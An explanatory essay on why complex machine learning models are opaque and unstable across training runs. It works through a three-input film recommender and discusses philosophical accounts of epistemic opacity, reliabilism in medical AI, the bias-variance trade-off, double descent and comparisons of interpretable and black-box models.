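# Opacity and performance instability in complex machine learning models, and why their predictions are hard to explain

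## Learned models, complexity and one worked example

A person may ask why a film streaming service put an unfamiliar title at the top of the page. The answer usually involves a machine learning model, which is a rule for turning inputs (here, the films the person has watched) into an output (a score for a film the person has not watched). A computer fitted the rule to records of what earlier users did, so nobody wrote it by hand.

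Three things make the person's question hard to answer. The model may be opaque, meaning the person cannot know or follow why it produces its outputs. Another copy of the model, fitted to the same records, might have recommended a different film. An explanation can also sound sensible without matching what the model computed.

Differences between trained copies of a model can change what users see. In *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of film recommender twice each, changing only the random starting point. On two collections of film ratings, the standard accuracy measures changed by at most 3.5 percent, but the lists of twenty films that users would have received changed much more. The average overlap between lists (films on both, divided by films on either) was between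 0.35 and 0.57. An overlap of 0.35 means that about ten of the twenty films are the same.

### A recommender with three inputs

A model small enough to work out by hand already shows much of the trouble. It decides whether to show a user one new film, and it has three inputs, A, B and C, one for each of three older films. Each input is 1 if the user has watched that film and 0 if not. The score is

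f = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.1B + 0.4AB

and the service shows the new film if the score exceeds 0.5. The product AB equals 1 only for a user who has watched both A and B. Someone who has watched all three films therefore scores 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.8 and gets the recommendation. Someone who has watched none scores 0.1 and does not. C is an input that does not appear in the formula, so watching it makes no difference to anyone, and four rows cover every user:

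| Films watched | Score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor B | 0.1 | no |
| A only | 0.3 | no |
| B only | 0.2 | no |
| both A and B | 0.8 | yes |

### Where the numbers come from

The four numbers in the formula are its parameters, the values that training sets. Training needs a loss, a measure of how far the model's outputs are from what happened. Suppose the service has records of earlier users, marked 1 if they went on to watch the new film and 0 if they did not. A common loss is the squared error, (outcome − score)², averaged over all users. Training sets the parameters to make this average as small as possible.

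Because this model is so small, the search has an exact answer. The best score for each row of the table is the fraction of users in that row who watched the new film. Training would therefore return f if 10 percent of the users who had seen neither A nor B watched the new film, 30 percent of those who had seen only A, 20 percent of those who had seen only B, and 80 percent of those who had seen both. The constant is 0.1, the number attached to A is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and the number attached to B is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The number attached to AB is what remains of the last row's score after subtracting those three, 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4.

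Large models have no such shortcut. To train a neural network, the computer starts from random parameter values, calculates the loss on a small batch of examples, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would lower the loss, and repeats this with the next batch, often many thousands of times. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) separates three of the sources of randomness in this process: the initial values, the order in which the examples arrive, and dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training. A random seed is the number that fixes all these choices, so changing it produces a different model even with the same data and code.

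Some models also draw random numbers each time they run after training. *Sequential Recommendation with Diffusion Models* (2023) describes a user who received three different top-five film lists from three random seeds. All the films were action, adventure or science fiction, in line with the user's history. The paper presents the variation as a benefit, since averaging over several seeds improved the recommendations.

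A low loss on the training records is weak evidence that a model is good, because a model can reproduce those records and still do badly on new ones. Engineers therefore hold some records back as a test set. A textbook from Manning describes the usual pattern, known as overfitting. After a few passes through the data, performance on unseen examples starts to diverge from performance on the training examples, which keeps improving.

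Test results are mostly averages. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines accuracy as the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions, so a model that gets 40 right and 10 wrong is 80 percent accurate. This average measures aggregate performance and leaves out which ten predictions were wrong. An average can also be quite steady from one seed to the next. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) reports seven training runs of a film recommender named TIGER, in which recall (roughly, how often the film held back for testing appeared in the top ten) stayed between 0.284 and 0.305. The lists that Betello and colleagues compared show that individual predictions can change a good deal even when the average is steady.

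### Linear models, trees and networks

A linear model, in the plain sense, multiplies each input by a number and adds up the results. f is not linear because of its AB term. If the service dropped that term and trained again, with equally many users in each row of the table, the result would be 0.4A + 0.3B. The four scores would then be 0, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.7. Each is off by 0.1, but every user still gets the same recommendation. With this small error, the model becomes very easy to read, because watching A adds 0.4 to any user's score.

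A decision tree is a series of questions that ends in a "leaf" holding the output. Two questions, whether the user has watched A and whether the user has watched B, lead to four leaves. With the values 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8 in those leaves, the tree reproduces f exactly. The answers leading to a leaf show why a user got that score.

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The small recommender can also be written this way. When A and B are each 0 or 1, the product AB equals max(0, A + B − 1), so one unit can compute it. But practical networks may have millions of units, with each layer feeding the next, and a single parameter in them seldom means anything on its own.

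The same function can therefore be written as a formula, a tree or a network, and the choice hardly matters at this size but does in larger models. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, call one class of models more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer questions about why a model classified a given input as it did. They prove that linear and tree-based models are strictly more interpretable than neural networks in this sense, given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP (the unproved but widely held belief that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check). Whether linear models or trees are more interpretable depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A further result suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones. These results concern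 computing effort rather than human understanding, since a computer can easily process a tree with ten thousand leaves that no reader could hold in mind.

### Three measures of complexity

People who call a model complex may mean that it has many parameters, that it is flexible, or that its inputs interact in many ways. A model can be complex in one of these senses but not in another.

Parameters are the easiest to count, and the count can mislead in both directions. Take f, with its four parameters, and write the 0.4 as a product of two numbers that training sets separately. The model now has five parameters and can produce exactly the scores it could produce before. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls parameter counting "a poor proxy for model complexity". Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, supplies the extreme case in the other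 direction, a smooth formula with a single adjustable number α that can match any dataset as closely as one likes:

f_α(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of a data point in the list and τ sets the precision. The digits of α contain the whole dataset, and the formula extracts them one stretch at a time. Storing a thousand data points at eight binary digits each takes about 2,400 decimal digits of α. The formula has only one parameter, but Boué shows that it is useless for predicting anything new.

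The effect of extra parameters also depends on where they go. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so one can enlarge it by adding leaves to each tree or by adding trees. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) tested the two separately in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. Adding leaves to each tree could eventually raise the test error, while adding trees did not. Two forests with the same total number of parameters can therefore behave very differently, so Curth and colleagues prefer an "effective" count of the parameters a model uses when it makes a prediction.

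Complexity is better understood as flexibility, meaning how many different input-output patterns a model can fit. Lecture notes from IIT Kharagpur use the term "capacity" for this. Wilson describes two precise measures of it. Rademacher complexity measures how well a model can fit random labels. The VC dimension is the largest number of data points for which the model can match every possible assignment of yes and no labels.

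The small recommender shows how the second of these works. With the AB term and four free parameters, training can produce any pattern of yes and no over the four rows of the table, so the VC dimension is 4. Without the AB term it is 3, because the model cannot recommend the film to all users who have watched exactly one of A and B and to no one else. In a model that only adds, the scores for "A only" and "B only" have the same sum as the scores for "neither" and "both", so the first two cannot both be above 0.5 while the other two are both at or below it.

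Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* illustrates this with house prices. A small house in a bad location costs 150,000. Being big alone adds 100,000, and a good location alone adds 50,000. If a big house in a good location costs 400,000, the interaction accounts for the remaining 100,000. The recommender also has an interaction, since watching A adds 0.2 for a user who has not seen B and 0.6 for a user who has.

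A model can be very flexible without having any interactions. If the inputs were minutes watched, for example, the model could add one curve for A to another for B, and each curve could be as wiggly as the data required. Interactions multiply the number of terms to explain. Three inputs allow eight terms (a constant, three single effects, three pairs and one triple), of which f uses four. The number grows as 2^p for p inputs, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out, so twenty films allow more than a million. The same paper notes that interactions usually weaken quickly as more inputs are involved, and that analysts commonly look only at single effects and selected pairs.

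### Dividing the credit between A and B

Even one interaction can make a prediction hard to explain. The user who has watched all three films scores 0.8, which is 0.7 more than the user who has watched none, but it is hard to say how much of that 0.7 is due to A and how much to B.

For a user with no films, adding A raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, so A gets 0.2. Adding B then raises the score to 0.8, so B gets 0.5. If B is added first instead, B gets 0.1 and A gets 0.6. Both calculations are correct and add up to 0.7, but the order changes which film appears to matter more.

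It is tempting to reply that the formula settles the matter, because it has 0.2 next to A and 0.1 next to B. Those numbers, however, depend on the decision to write "watched" as 1. Let a and b be 1 when the user has *not* watched the film. The same function is then

f = 0.8 − 0.6a − 0.5b + 0.4ab

Every user gets the same score as before, and the numbers next to the two films are now 0.6 and 0.5.

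Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with the product x₁x₂, where both inputs are 1. With a starting point of (0, 0), two standard methods give each input half the credit. With a starting point of (1, 0), one of those methods, Integrated Gradients, gives all the credit to the second input. Sarpong and Commey consider both results valid because they answer different comparison questions, and conclude that no method for assigning such credit is free of assumptions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) sorts existing methods partly by whether they leave interactions out, split them equally among the inputs involved, or count them in full for each one. Under these three policies, the 0.4 in f is left out, split equally between the two inputs, or credited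 in full to both.

The ambiguity comes from the AB term, not from opacity, since the whole model fits on one line and anyone can check it. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) notes that models without interactions split uniquely into one effect per input, so the ambiguity disappears. In the simpler recommender, 0.4A + 0.3B, film A contributes 0.4 and film B contributes 0.3 to the score of a user who has watched both, whichever film is counted first.

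## What it means for a model to be opaque

Whether a model is opaque depends on the person trying to understand it as well as on the model itself. An engineer who has the formula for a small film recommender can see why a user got a given score, but the user, who sees only the film at the top of the page, can't.

### Secrecy, lack of skill and scale

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), a paper that much of the later debate builds on, distinguishes three reasons people can fail to understand a system. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, summarise them as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the character of machine learning itself, together with the scale it needs to work well.

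The recommender could be opaque in any of these ways. The service might refuse to publish the formula. It might publish the formula, but a user who has forgotten school algebra couldn't understand it. Or the formula might have ten million terms, and then even the service's own engineers couldn't understand it.

One of Burrell's examples of this last problem is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person explaining how to recognise an 8 would probably mention two closed loops. The network's weights (the parameters that multiply its inputs) do not divide the task into loops and strokes, so printing them all out produces pages of numbers that do not correspond to steps in human reasoning.

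Publishing a model ends its secrecy, and teaching gives people the skill to read it, but neither shortens a model with ten million terms. For such a model, Burrell suggests removing inputs that do not matter to the result. In the small recommender, this would remove C. Removing such inputs may not simplify a large model much, because most inputs may matter to somebody's result.

### Opaque to whom, and when

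*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell does not define opacity itself. The usual definition comes from Paul Humphreys, a philosopher writing about computer simulations. Durán and Formanek (2018) quote it in *Grounds for trust*: a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and Durán and Formanek take the relevant elements to be the steps that would justify the result.

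A person may be unable to examine the steps of a computation because the computer generates and discards them too fast, or because there are too many to check in the time available, even with every step on paper. Someone who knows how a processor works could justify each step of a program that prints "hello world", but many programs are too long for anyone to do this. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of its relevant elements. People have limited time and memory, so most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to them.

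Opacity can also change over time. A formula that is opaque to a user may stop being so if the service publishes it.

The word "all" makes the definition strict. By this definition, a program is opaque to an engineer who has forgotten one relevant line, just as a model is opaque to someone looking at its billion weights. San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which is closer to how people use the word. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects to the emphasis on the person and argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from anyone's limitations. But a definition relative to a person can allow for this, because it specifies who cannot follow the process without specifying why.

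### The rule, the code and the run

Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three things someone may want to know about how a system works. Functional transparency is knowing the rule that turns inputs into outputs, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with the actual machine and data.

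For the recommender, f is the rule. The code might multiply A by B or compute max(0, A + B − 1), and someone who knows only f cannot tell which. If the service has lost the record that a user watched B, the user scores 0.3 instead of 0.8, and someone reading the formula and the code cannot tell why.

Creel's examples show that such gaps cause errors. Cosmologists found coding mistakes in their standard software only when they ran the same model through two packages and compared the results. Cosmic rays can flip stored bits in telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the program would not reveal that.

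Humphreys sometimes describes opaque processes as too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, yet a person can read the log afterwards. The difficulty arises when the log would take longer than a lifetime to read. Even a readable log may not explain the result. A person with the weights and an image could trace a small network's calculation neuron by neuron to its final classification but, Creel argues, would still not know why the network got the image right or how much each neuron contributed.

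Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton also asks whether people understand the training procedure. They can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for modern deep learning.

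A model's training can be opaque independently of the model itself. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* takes two terms from Anders Søgaard to describe this. Training opacity means that experts cannot say how the data led to the parameters, and inference opacity means that they cannot say why an input led to an output. Training opacity is common because tiny changes in the data, or in their order, can change the resulting model. The small recommender has neither kind of opacity, since its formula is short and anyone with the records can recompute its four numbers.

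### Complexity, randomness and unpredictability

Opaque models are often also complex, random or hard to predict, but opacity is a separate property. For example, a table with its own score for each of a million kinds of user can fit any pattern across those users, so it is extremely complex in the sense of being flexible. But anyone can follow a single output by finding the right row.

Unpredictability and opacity can each occur without the other. Few people can predict the middle digits of the product of two twenty-digit numbers, but anyone who knows long multiplication can follow the steps that produce them. A user who notices that a streaming service always puts its own new films first can predict the next recommendation without knowing the reason for it.

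Four cases put more pressure on the definitions.

| System | Complex? | Random? | Opaque to an outsider? | Opaque to an expert with full access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret five-line scorecard | no | no | yes | no |
| Neural network with published weights | yes | not necessarily, once trained | yes | largely |
| Linear model with 10,000 inputs | fairly | no | yes | partly |
| Public lottery | no | yes | no | no |

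A lender might use a scorecard that adds up points for five items, and refuse anyone who scores below a cutoff. The clerk can understand the scorecard, but it is opaque to an applicant who isn't allowed to see it. Disclosing it would fix this, but the lender may have a reason to keep it secret. Lipton notes that people can improve a credit score without becoming likelier to repay, for instance by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before. Creel sets concealment aside to study the opacity that skilled people face. This is reasonable for a philosopher of science, but a refused applicant has as much trouble with a secret scorecard as with a neural network.

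The published network is opaque even though nobody is hiding anything. *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* observes that an expert could troubleshoot ChatGPT's code but could not interpret its weights. Similarly, Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) says that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps to a language model's output in real time. More time would not help much. A language model with a billion weights performs roughly one multiplication per weight for every word or part of a word it writes. A person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to do the multiplications for just one of these. Open weights are still useful because outside experts can experiment on the network, and interpretability research has recovered parts of what language models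 compute.

The linear model is harder to classify. At the same speed, a person could simulate it in less than three hours, since it needs only 10,000 multiplications. Lipton nevertheless argues that a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The meaning of a single weight can depend on which other inputs the model has. In Lipton's example, a model may associate vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity. And if a user has watched 400 of the 10,000 films and each adds 0.002 to the score, for a total of 0.8, every contribution is visible, but no short explanation of why the service recommended the film would be complete.

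A lottery that draws ten winners from a thousand numbered tickets is random and unpredictable but not opaque. If a loser asks why someone else won, the answer is that the other number came up, and there is nothing more to know. If the organisers draw the numbers behind closed doors, the players know the rule but lack run transparency. A computerised lottery can solve this by publishing its random seed afterwards, so that anyone can repeat the draw. A recommender that uses random numbers may well be opaque, but the randomness is usually not the main obstacle to understanding it.

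### The argument that reliability is enough

Opacity may not matter if the system is usually right. Durán and Formanek defend a view of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. One of Goldman's examples is an espresso machine. If the machine is reliable, tomorrow's cup will probably be good, and the owner does not need to understand how it works.

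Applied to opaque models, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person has good reason to believe an output if it comes from a process that is usually right.
2. People can establish that a process is usually right without following its steps.
3. They have established this for some opaque systems.
4. So a person can have good reason to believe the output of an opaque system.

This does not show that opacity is harmless unless we also assume that good reason to believe the output is all anyone needs. Durán and Jongsma, who apply the theory to medicine, reject that assumption. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups may believe the algorithm, but that belief does not settle what they should do.

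Durán and Formanek offer four sources of evidence for establishing a model's reliability from the outside. First, engineers can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Second, they can check whether differently built models agree, as one team did with two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people. Third, they can look at the record of past successes and failures. Fourth, they can ask experts. Some sources are stronger than others, and expert opinion alone is rather weak, but Durán and Formanek give no measure of how much each one counts.

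Alex London, another philosopher, finds the opacity of powerful models "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making", according to *Putting explainable AI in context*. Doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. London holds that when knowledge of causes is patchy, careful testing matters most, and that valuing explanations above it harms patients. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the related charge that a preference for interpretable systems may be a "lethal prejudice". They defend the preference partly by arguing that clinicians may choose an interpretable system over a more accurate black box. This matters to designers, since an accurate system that doctors ignore helps nobody, but it does not show that doctors are right to prefer the interpretable one.

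Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations cannot give people the reason to trust a model that they want. If a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of a scan led to a diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to trust that program too, and it may be just as opaque. This is a good argument against untested heat maps, but a weaker one against a model simple enough for people to read directly. Reliabilism has a similar regress, because the methods that establish reliability must themselves be reliable. Durán and Formanek accept this and admit that they cannot say where the regress ends.

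Even the defenders do not consider high test accuracy sufficient. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure for which guessing gives 0.5. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggested that the original result was more than memorisation. Durán still denies that facial features could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. For Durán, reliability is a propensity to be right, and it depends on sound scientific practice and outside scrutiny as well as on scores.

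This answers critics who think reliabilism amounts to trusting a test result. It also makes premise 2 harder to satisfy, because rejecting the network requires knowing that it bases its predictions on people's faces. That was obvious here because photographs were its only input, but finding out what a model with thousands of inputs relies on might require some transparency.

### Old data and averages

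In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine an algorithm that becomes less accurate as circumstances change. It diagnoses the severity of cancer in a district with a toxic factory, and in doubtful cases from that postcode it rightly favours a serious diagnosis. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still favours a serious diagnosis, so patients have unnecessary operations.

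The defenders can reply that a model judged reliable may not stay reliable. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma say that their list of indicators is open and could include, for example, measures of a system's uncertainty. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) presents a more cautious version of the theory, in which reliability provides only "defeasible reasons", which new information can overturn. It also counts continuing audits and stress tests among the signs of reliability.

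That works if the new information arrives. In the factory case it may not, because a surgeon who removes a harmless tumour never learns that it would have stayed harmless. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment. A doctor who could see the postcode's weight in the model, and who knew about the factory, might have noticed it sooner.

A pneumonia model that Lipton discusses rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, which was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept these patients alive. The model did predict what it was trained to predict, and a hospital should test it for its actual use. But someone still has to notice that predicting who will die under existing treatment differs from deciding who needs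 urgent care, and reading the model is one way to notice this.

A model's overall accuracy can also hide poor performance on some groups. Suppose a system diagnoses 1,000 patients. It correctly diagnoses 97 percent of the 900 younger patients and 60 percent of the 100 older ones, while a doctor correctly diagnoses 90 percent of each group. The system makes more correct diagnoses overall, 933 to the doctor's 900, but an older patient should prefer the doctor. Lipton points out that trust may depend on which cases a model gets right as well as on how many. Overall accuracy can also hide changes in individual predictions when engineers retrain the model.

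Researchers can measure reliability separately for older patients, but each patient belongs to many groups, and narrower groups contain fewer test cases. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that comparing a doctor with a system at different levels can lead to different conclusions, and that people therefore cannot yet use computational reliabilism to decide which to follow when the two disagree.

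### Whether doctors owe patients a reason

Even an accurate diagnosis may fall short of proper care if the doctor cannot explain it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain diagnoses and treatments, out of respect for a patient's dignity and autonomy. Véliz and colleagues add that a recommendation can contain hidden value judgements. An algorithm that proposes chemotherapy may have weighed a longer life against more pain, and if it is opaque, the patient cannot see how it made that trade-off or object to it. Opacity also makes decisions hard to contest outside medicine. Lipton argues that if people are to contest a decision, an explanation must make claims that someone could prove false and give them a way to get the decision changed.

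Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already use MRI scanners they do not fully understand and remain responsible for the results. They blame threats to patients' autonomy on a lack of choice rather than on opacity. A system could rank several suitable treatments, the doctor could explain the risks and side effects of each, and the patient could choose. Véliz and colleagues grant that medicine has long used poorly understood treatments, but argue that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. Another difference they see is that people decide how algorithms work.

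The proposal to leave the decision with a doctor also assumes that the doctor can judge the model's output. Barot (2024), in *Predicting without explaining, or when algorithmic opacity muddies the waters*, doubts this because people who cannot evaluate a suggestion fall back on their own intuition or on a general habit of trust or suspicion. Barot cites a 1999 study by Goodwin and Fildes in which people given reliable marketing forecasts at best tended to ignore them and at worst made them less accurate by adjusting them.

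Training can help people decide when to rely on a model, even if they don't learn how it works. Barot describes experiments by Mozannar and colleagues (2022), who showed people selected examples of an AI system's successes and failures on questions about written passages. Afterwards the participants were better at deciding when to leave the answer to the system. A doctor with similar training could tell a patient that the system is usually right in cases like this one, but couldn't say what in the scan had led to the diagnosis.

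## Whether more complex models make more errors

People who say that complex models make more errors may mean that they have a higher average error, that their errors are harder to find, or that their errors are less predictable, so that another copy or another run would have made different ones. A model can have any of these problems without the others. The claim about average error is generally false.

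### Bias, variance and noise

A prediction can miss because the model is consistently wrong, because the model is inconsistent, or because the outcome was partly a matter of chance. A short derivation shows how much each contributes. Suppose that users of a certain kind watch the new film with probability t. Write the outcome for one such user (1 or 0) as y = t + ε, where ε is the part due to chance and averages zero. Let p be the model's score for these users. It depends on the random seed and on the records that the service happened to collect, and m is its average over many trainings. Then

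y − p = (t − m) + (m − p) + ε

Now square both sides and average over users and trainings. The cross terms vanish, because m − p and ε both average zero and a new user's choice does not depend on how the training went. This leaves

average squared error = (t − m)² + average of (p − m)² + average of ε²

or squared bias plus variance plus noise.

Suppose the true value t is 0.45. A simple model gives 0.55 after every training run, so its bias is 0.10, its variance is zero and its error (leaving out noise) is 0.01. A complex model gives 0.25 after half of its training runs and 0.65 after the other half. Its average is 0.45, so it has no bias, but each score is 0.20 away from that average, so its error is 0.04. Noise adds 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 to the error of both models, and neither can remove it.

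The simple model therefore has the lower squared error. But the recommender's cutoff is 0.5, so it shouldn't recommend the film to a user with a true value of 0.45. The simple model recommends it every time, while the complex one does so half the time. Which model makes more errors depends on whether we measure squared error or count wrong recommendations.

Averaging the scores of several models can also reduce variance, but not bias. If the service trains copies of the complex model independently and averages their scores, the variance is divided by the number of copies. With five copies, the error falls to 0.008, below that of the simple model. Averaging five copies of the simple model does not reduce its error.

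### Overfitting

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) summarises the textbook view of complexity. In this view, a model with too little flexibility misses real patterns (high bias), while one with too much also fits chance patterns in the training data (high variance). As flexibility increases, error on new data therefore follows a U-shaped curve and is lowest at a "sweet spot" between the two extremes.

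The small film recommender also has a level of complexity that minimizes its error. With the AB term, each row's score is the fraction of its users who watched the film. This fraction is right on average, and its variance is q(1 − q)/n, where q is the true rate and n is the number of users in the row. For true rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, the variance averages 0.155/n over the four rows. The simpler model, without the AB term, is off by 0.1 in every row however many records it gets, so its squared bias is 0.01. But its average variance is only three quarters as large, about 0.116/n, because it estimates three parameters instead of four.

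Changing only the amount of data can change which of the two models has the lower expected error. With three users in each row, the simpler model has the lower error, 0.049 against 0.052. With four users, the errors are almost equal. With 100 users, the more complex model has the lower error, 0.0016 against 0.0112.

### Double descent and scaling laws

Many neural networks fit their training records perfectly and still do well on new ones, although on the textbook view such models are far too complex and should do badly. Belkin and colleagues reconciled this finding with the textbook U-shaped error curve by extending the curve. As a model grows, its test error falls, then rises to a peak around the size at which the model can just fit every training record (the interpolation threshold), and then falls again, typically below its first low point. They called this pattern double descent.

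In one experiment, researchers trained a simplified network, whose first-layer weights were random and fixed, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. When the network had 10,000 features, just enough to fit the training images exactly, it was useless for classifying new digits. As they added more features, it became more accurate than any smaller version.

A model that already fits all its training data can still improve as it grows. Belkin and colleagues suggest this is because a larger model can fit the same records in many ways, some smoother than others. They fitted a curve to ten points using 40 random pieces and then 4,000. The larger model's curve was smoother, and a measure of the overall size of its coefficients was about 159, compared with about 695 for the smaller model. If training favours small coefficients, extra parameters can make the fitted function simpler.

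Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern image and translation networks. They define the "effective model complexity" of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it can reach almost zero training error. Extra complexity lowers the test error when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples available, but may raise it when the two are close. Their explanation is that at this point effectively only one model fits the training data, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels ruins its performance on other data.

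More data can also increase test error near the threshold, because it moves the peak towards larger models. For translation networks of some sizes, training on 4.5 times as many sentences made the test results worse.

Belkin and colleagues obtained the double descent curve for random forests by first enlarging the trees and then adding more of them. The separate tests by Curth and colleagues suggest that the second descent comes from averaging more trees rather than from making each tree more flexible.

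Engineers often don't see the peak. According to OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, it appears in networks trained without early stopping (ending training before the model has fitted every record) or regularization (for example, a penalty on large parameter values). Some large networks also never reach the threshold. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet, about a million images in a thousand categories, may take a billion parameters, which is more than many networks built for it had. The ordinary U-shaped curve is still the better guide for such networks.

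The benefit of size is clearest in language models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) notes in its summary of "scaling laws" that their loss falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters and α is a positive constant. If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 21 percent less loss. Similar laws hold for the amount of data and computation.

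Double descent and scaling laws show that more complex models don't always have a higher average error, but not that they always have a lower one. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) concludes that larger models are generally more likely to outperform smaller ones when trained with enough labelled data, few wrong labels and early stopping, and those conditions are often not met.

### Little data, noisy labels and new populations

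Noise and scarce data combine to cause errors. In the recommender, the variance q(1 − q)/n would be zero if all the users in a row made the same choice, so one user per row would be enough. The more the users in a row differ, the more of them a flexible model needs. Wrong labels have a similar effect. Nakkiran and colleagues saw double descent most strongly when they deliberately mislabelled some of the training data, although a peak also appeared in some experiments without added errors. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) notes that the peak gets higher as the share of wrong labels rises.

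When the population changes, the true value t changes but the trained model does not, so even a model that was unbiased becomes biased. A flexible model is more vulnerable to this if it has fitted patterns specific to the old population.

*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 tabular datasets (data in rows and columns). Three of the models were tabular foundation models, which are large networks already trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. They use the labelled rows of a new table to predict the labels of other rows, without further training.

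For ordinary tasks, the benchmark holds back randomly chosen rows for testing, so patients from one hospital can appear in both the training and the test data. For "grouped" tasks, it keeps all of a hospital's rows together, so the model must predict for hospitals that were not in the training data. The foundation models dominated the ordinary tasks on small tables but were not competitive on the grouped ones. Tree-based models and conventional neural networks, which are not simple models, did best on the grouped tasks. A new population can therefore change which model is best without favoring the simplest one.

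Whether the population is new depends on what the model is for. An investigator looking for past fraud can test a model on a random sample of old transactions. A bank that wants to stop fraud as it happens should test only on transactions later than those in the training data, because a random sample would make the model look better than it is.

### Simple and complex models on tables

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, opposes relying on after-the-fact explanations of opaque models. She also argues that people do not usually have to give up accuracy to get a model they can read. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026) reports the case she made for this in a keynote that year. One example is a public competition that used credit data from the scoring company FICO. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it, because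 they assumed no readable model could be as accurate. Rudin's team built scoring systems that fit on a single slide and were as accurate as the black boxes.

Rudin's explanation starts with the fact that people with identical records behave differently, so nobody can predict perfectly who will repay a loan or commit another crime. Because of this noise, many different models come about equally close to the best possible accuracy, and some of them are likely to be simple. Rudin thinks researchers missed these because their search methods were poor. Many tree-building programs, for example, choose one question at a time without looking ahead. If people like a film only when they have watched exactly one of two other films, asking about either one alone may not improve the prediction, and such a program may stop before it finds the small tree that predicts everyone's preference correctly.

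Broader comparisons give this some support. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90 percent of the predictive power of potentially very complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The remaining few percent could still be worth a lot to a lender. In *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven generalized additive models with seven commonly used machine learning models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a generalized additive model as one that allows a curve of any shape for each input's influence and adds the results, so a reader can inspect one curve at a time. Kruschel and colleagues found no strict trade-off between accuracy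 and interpretability, which means that an interpretable model isn't necessarily less accurate, though it may be in some cases.

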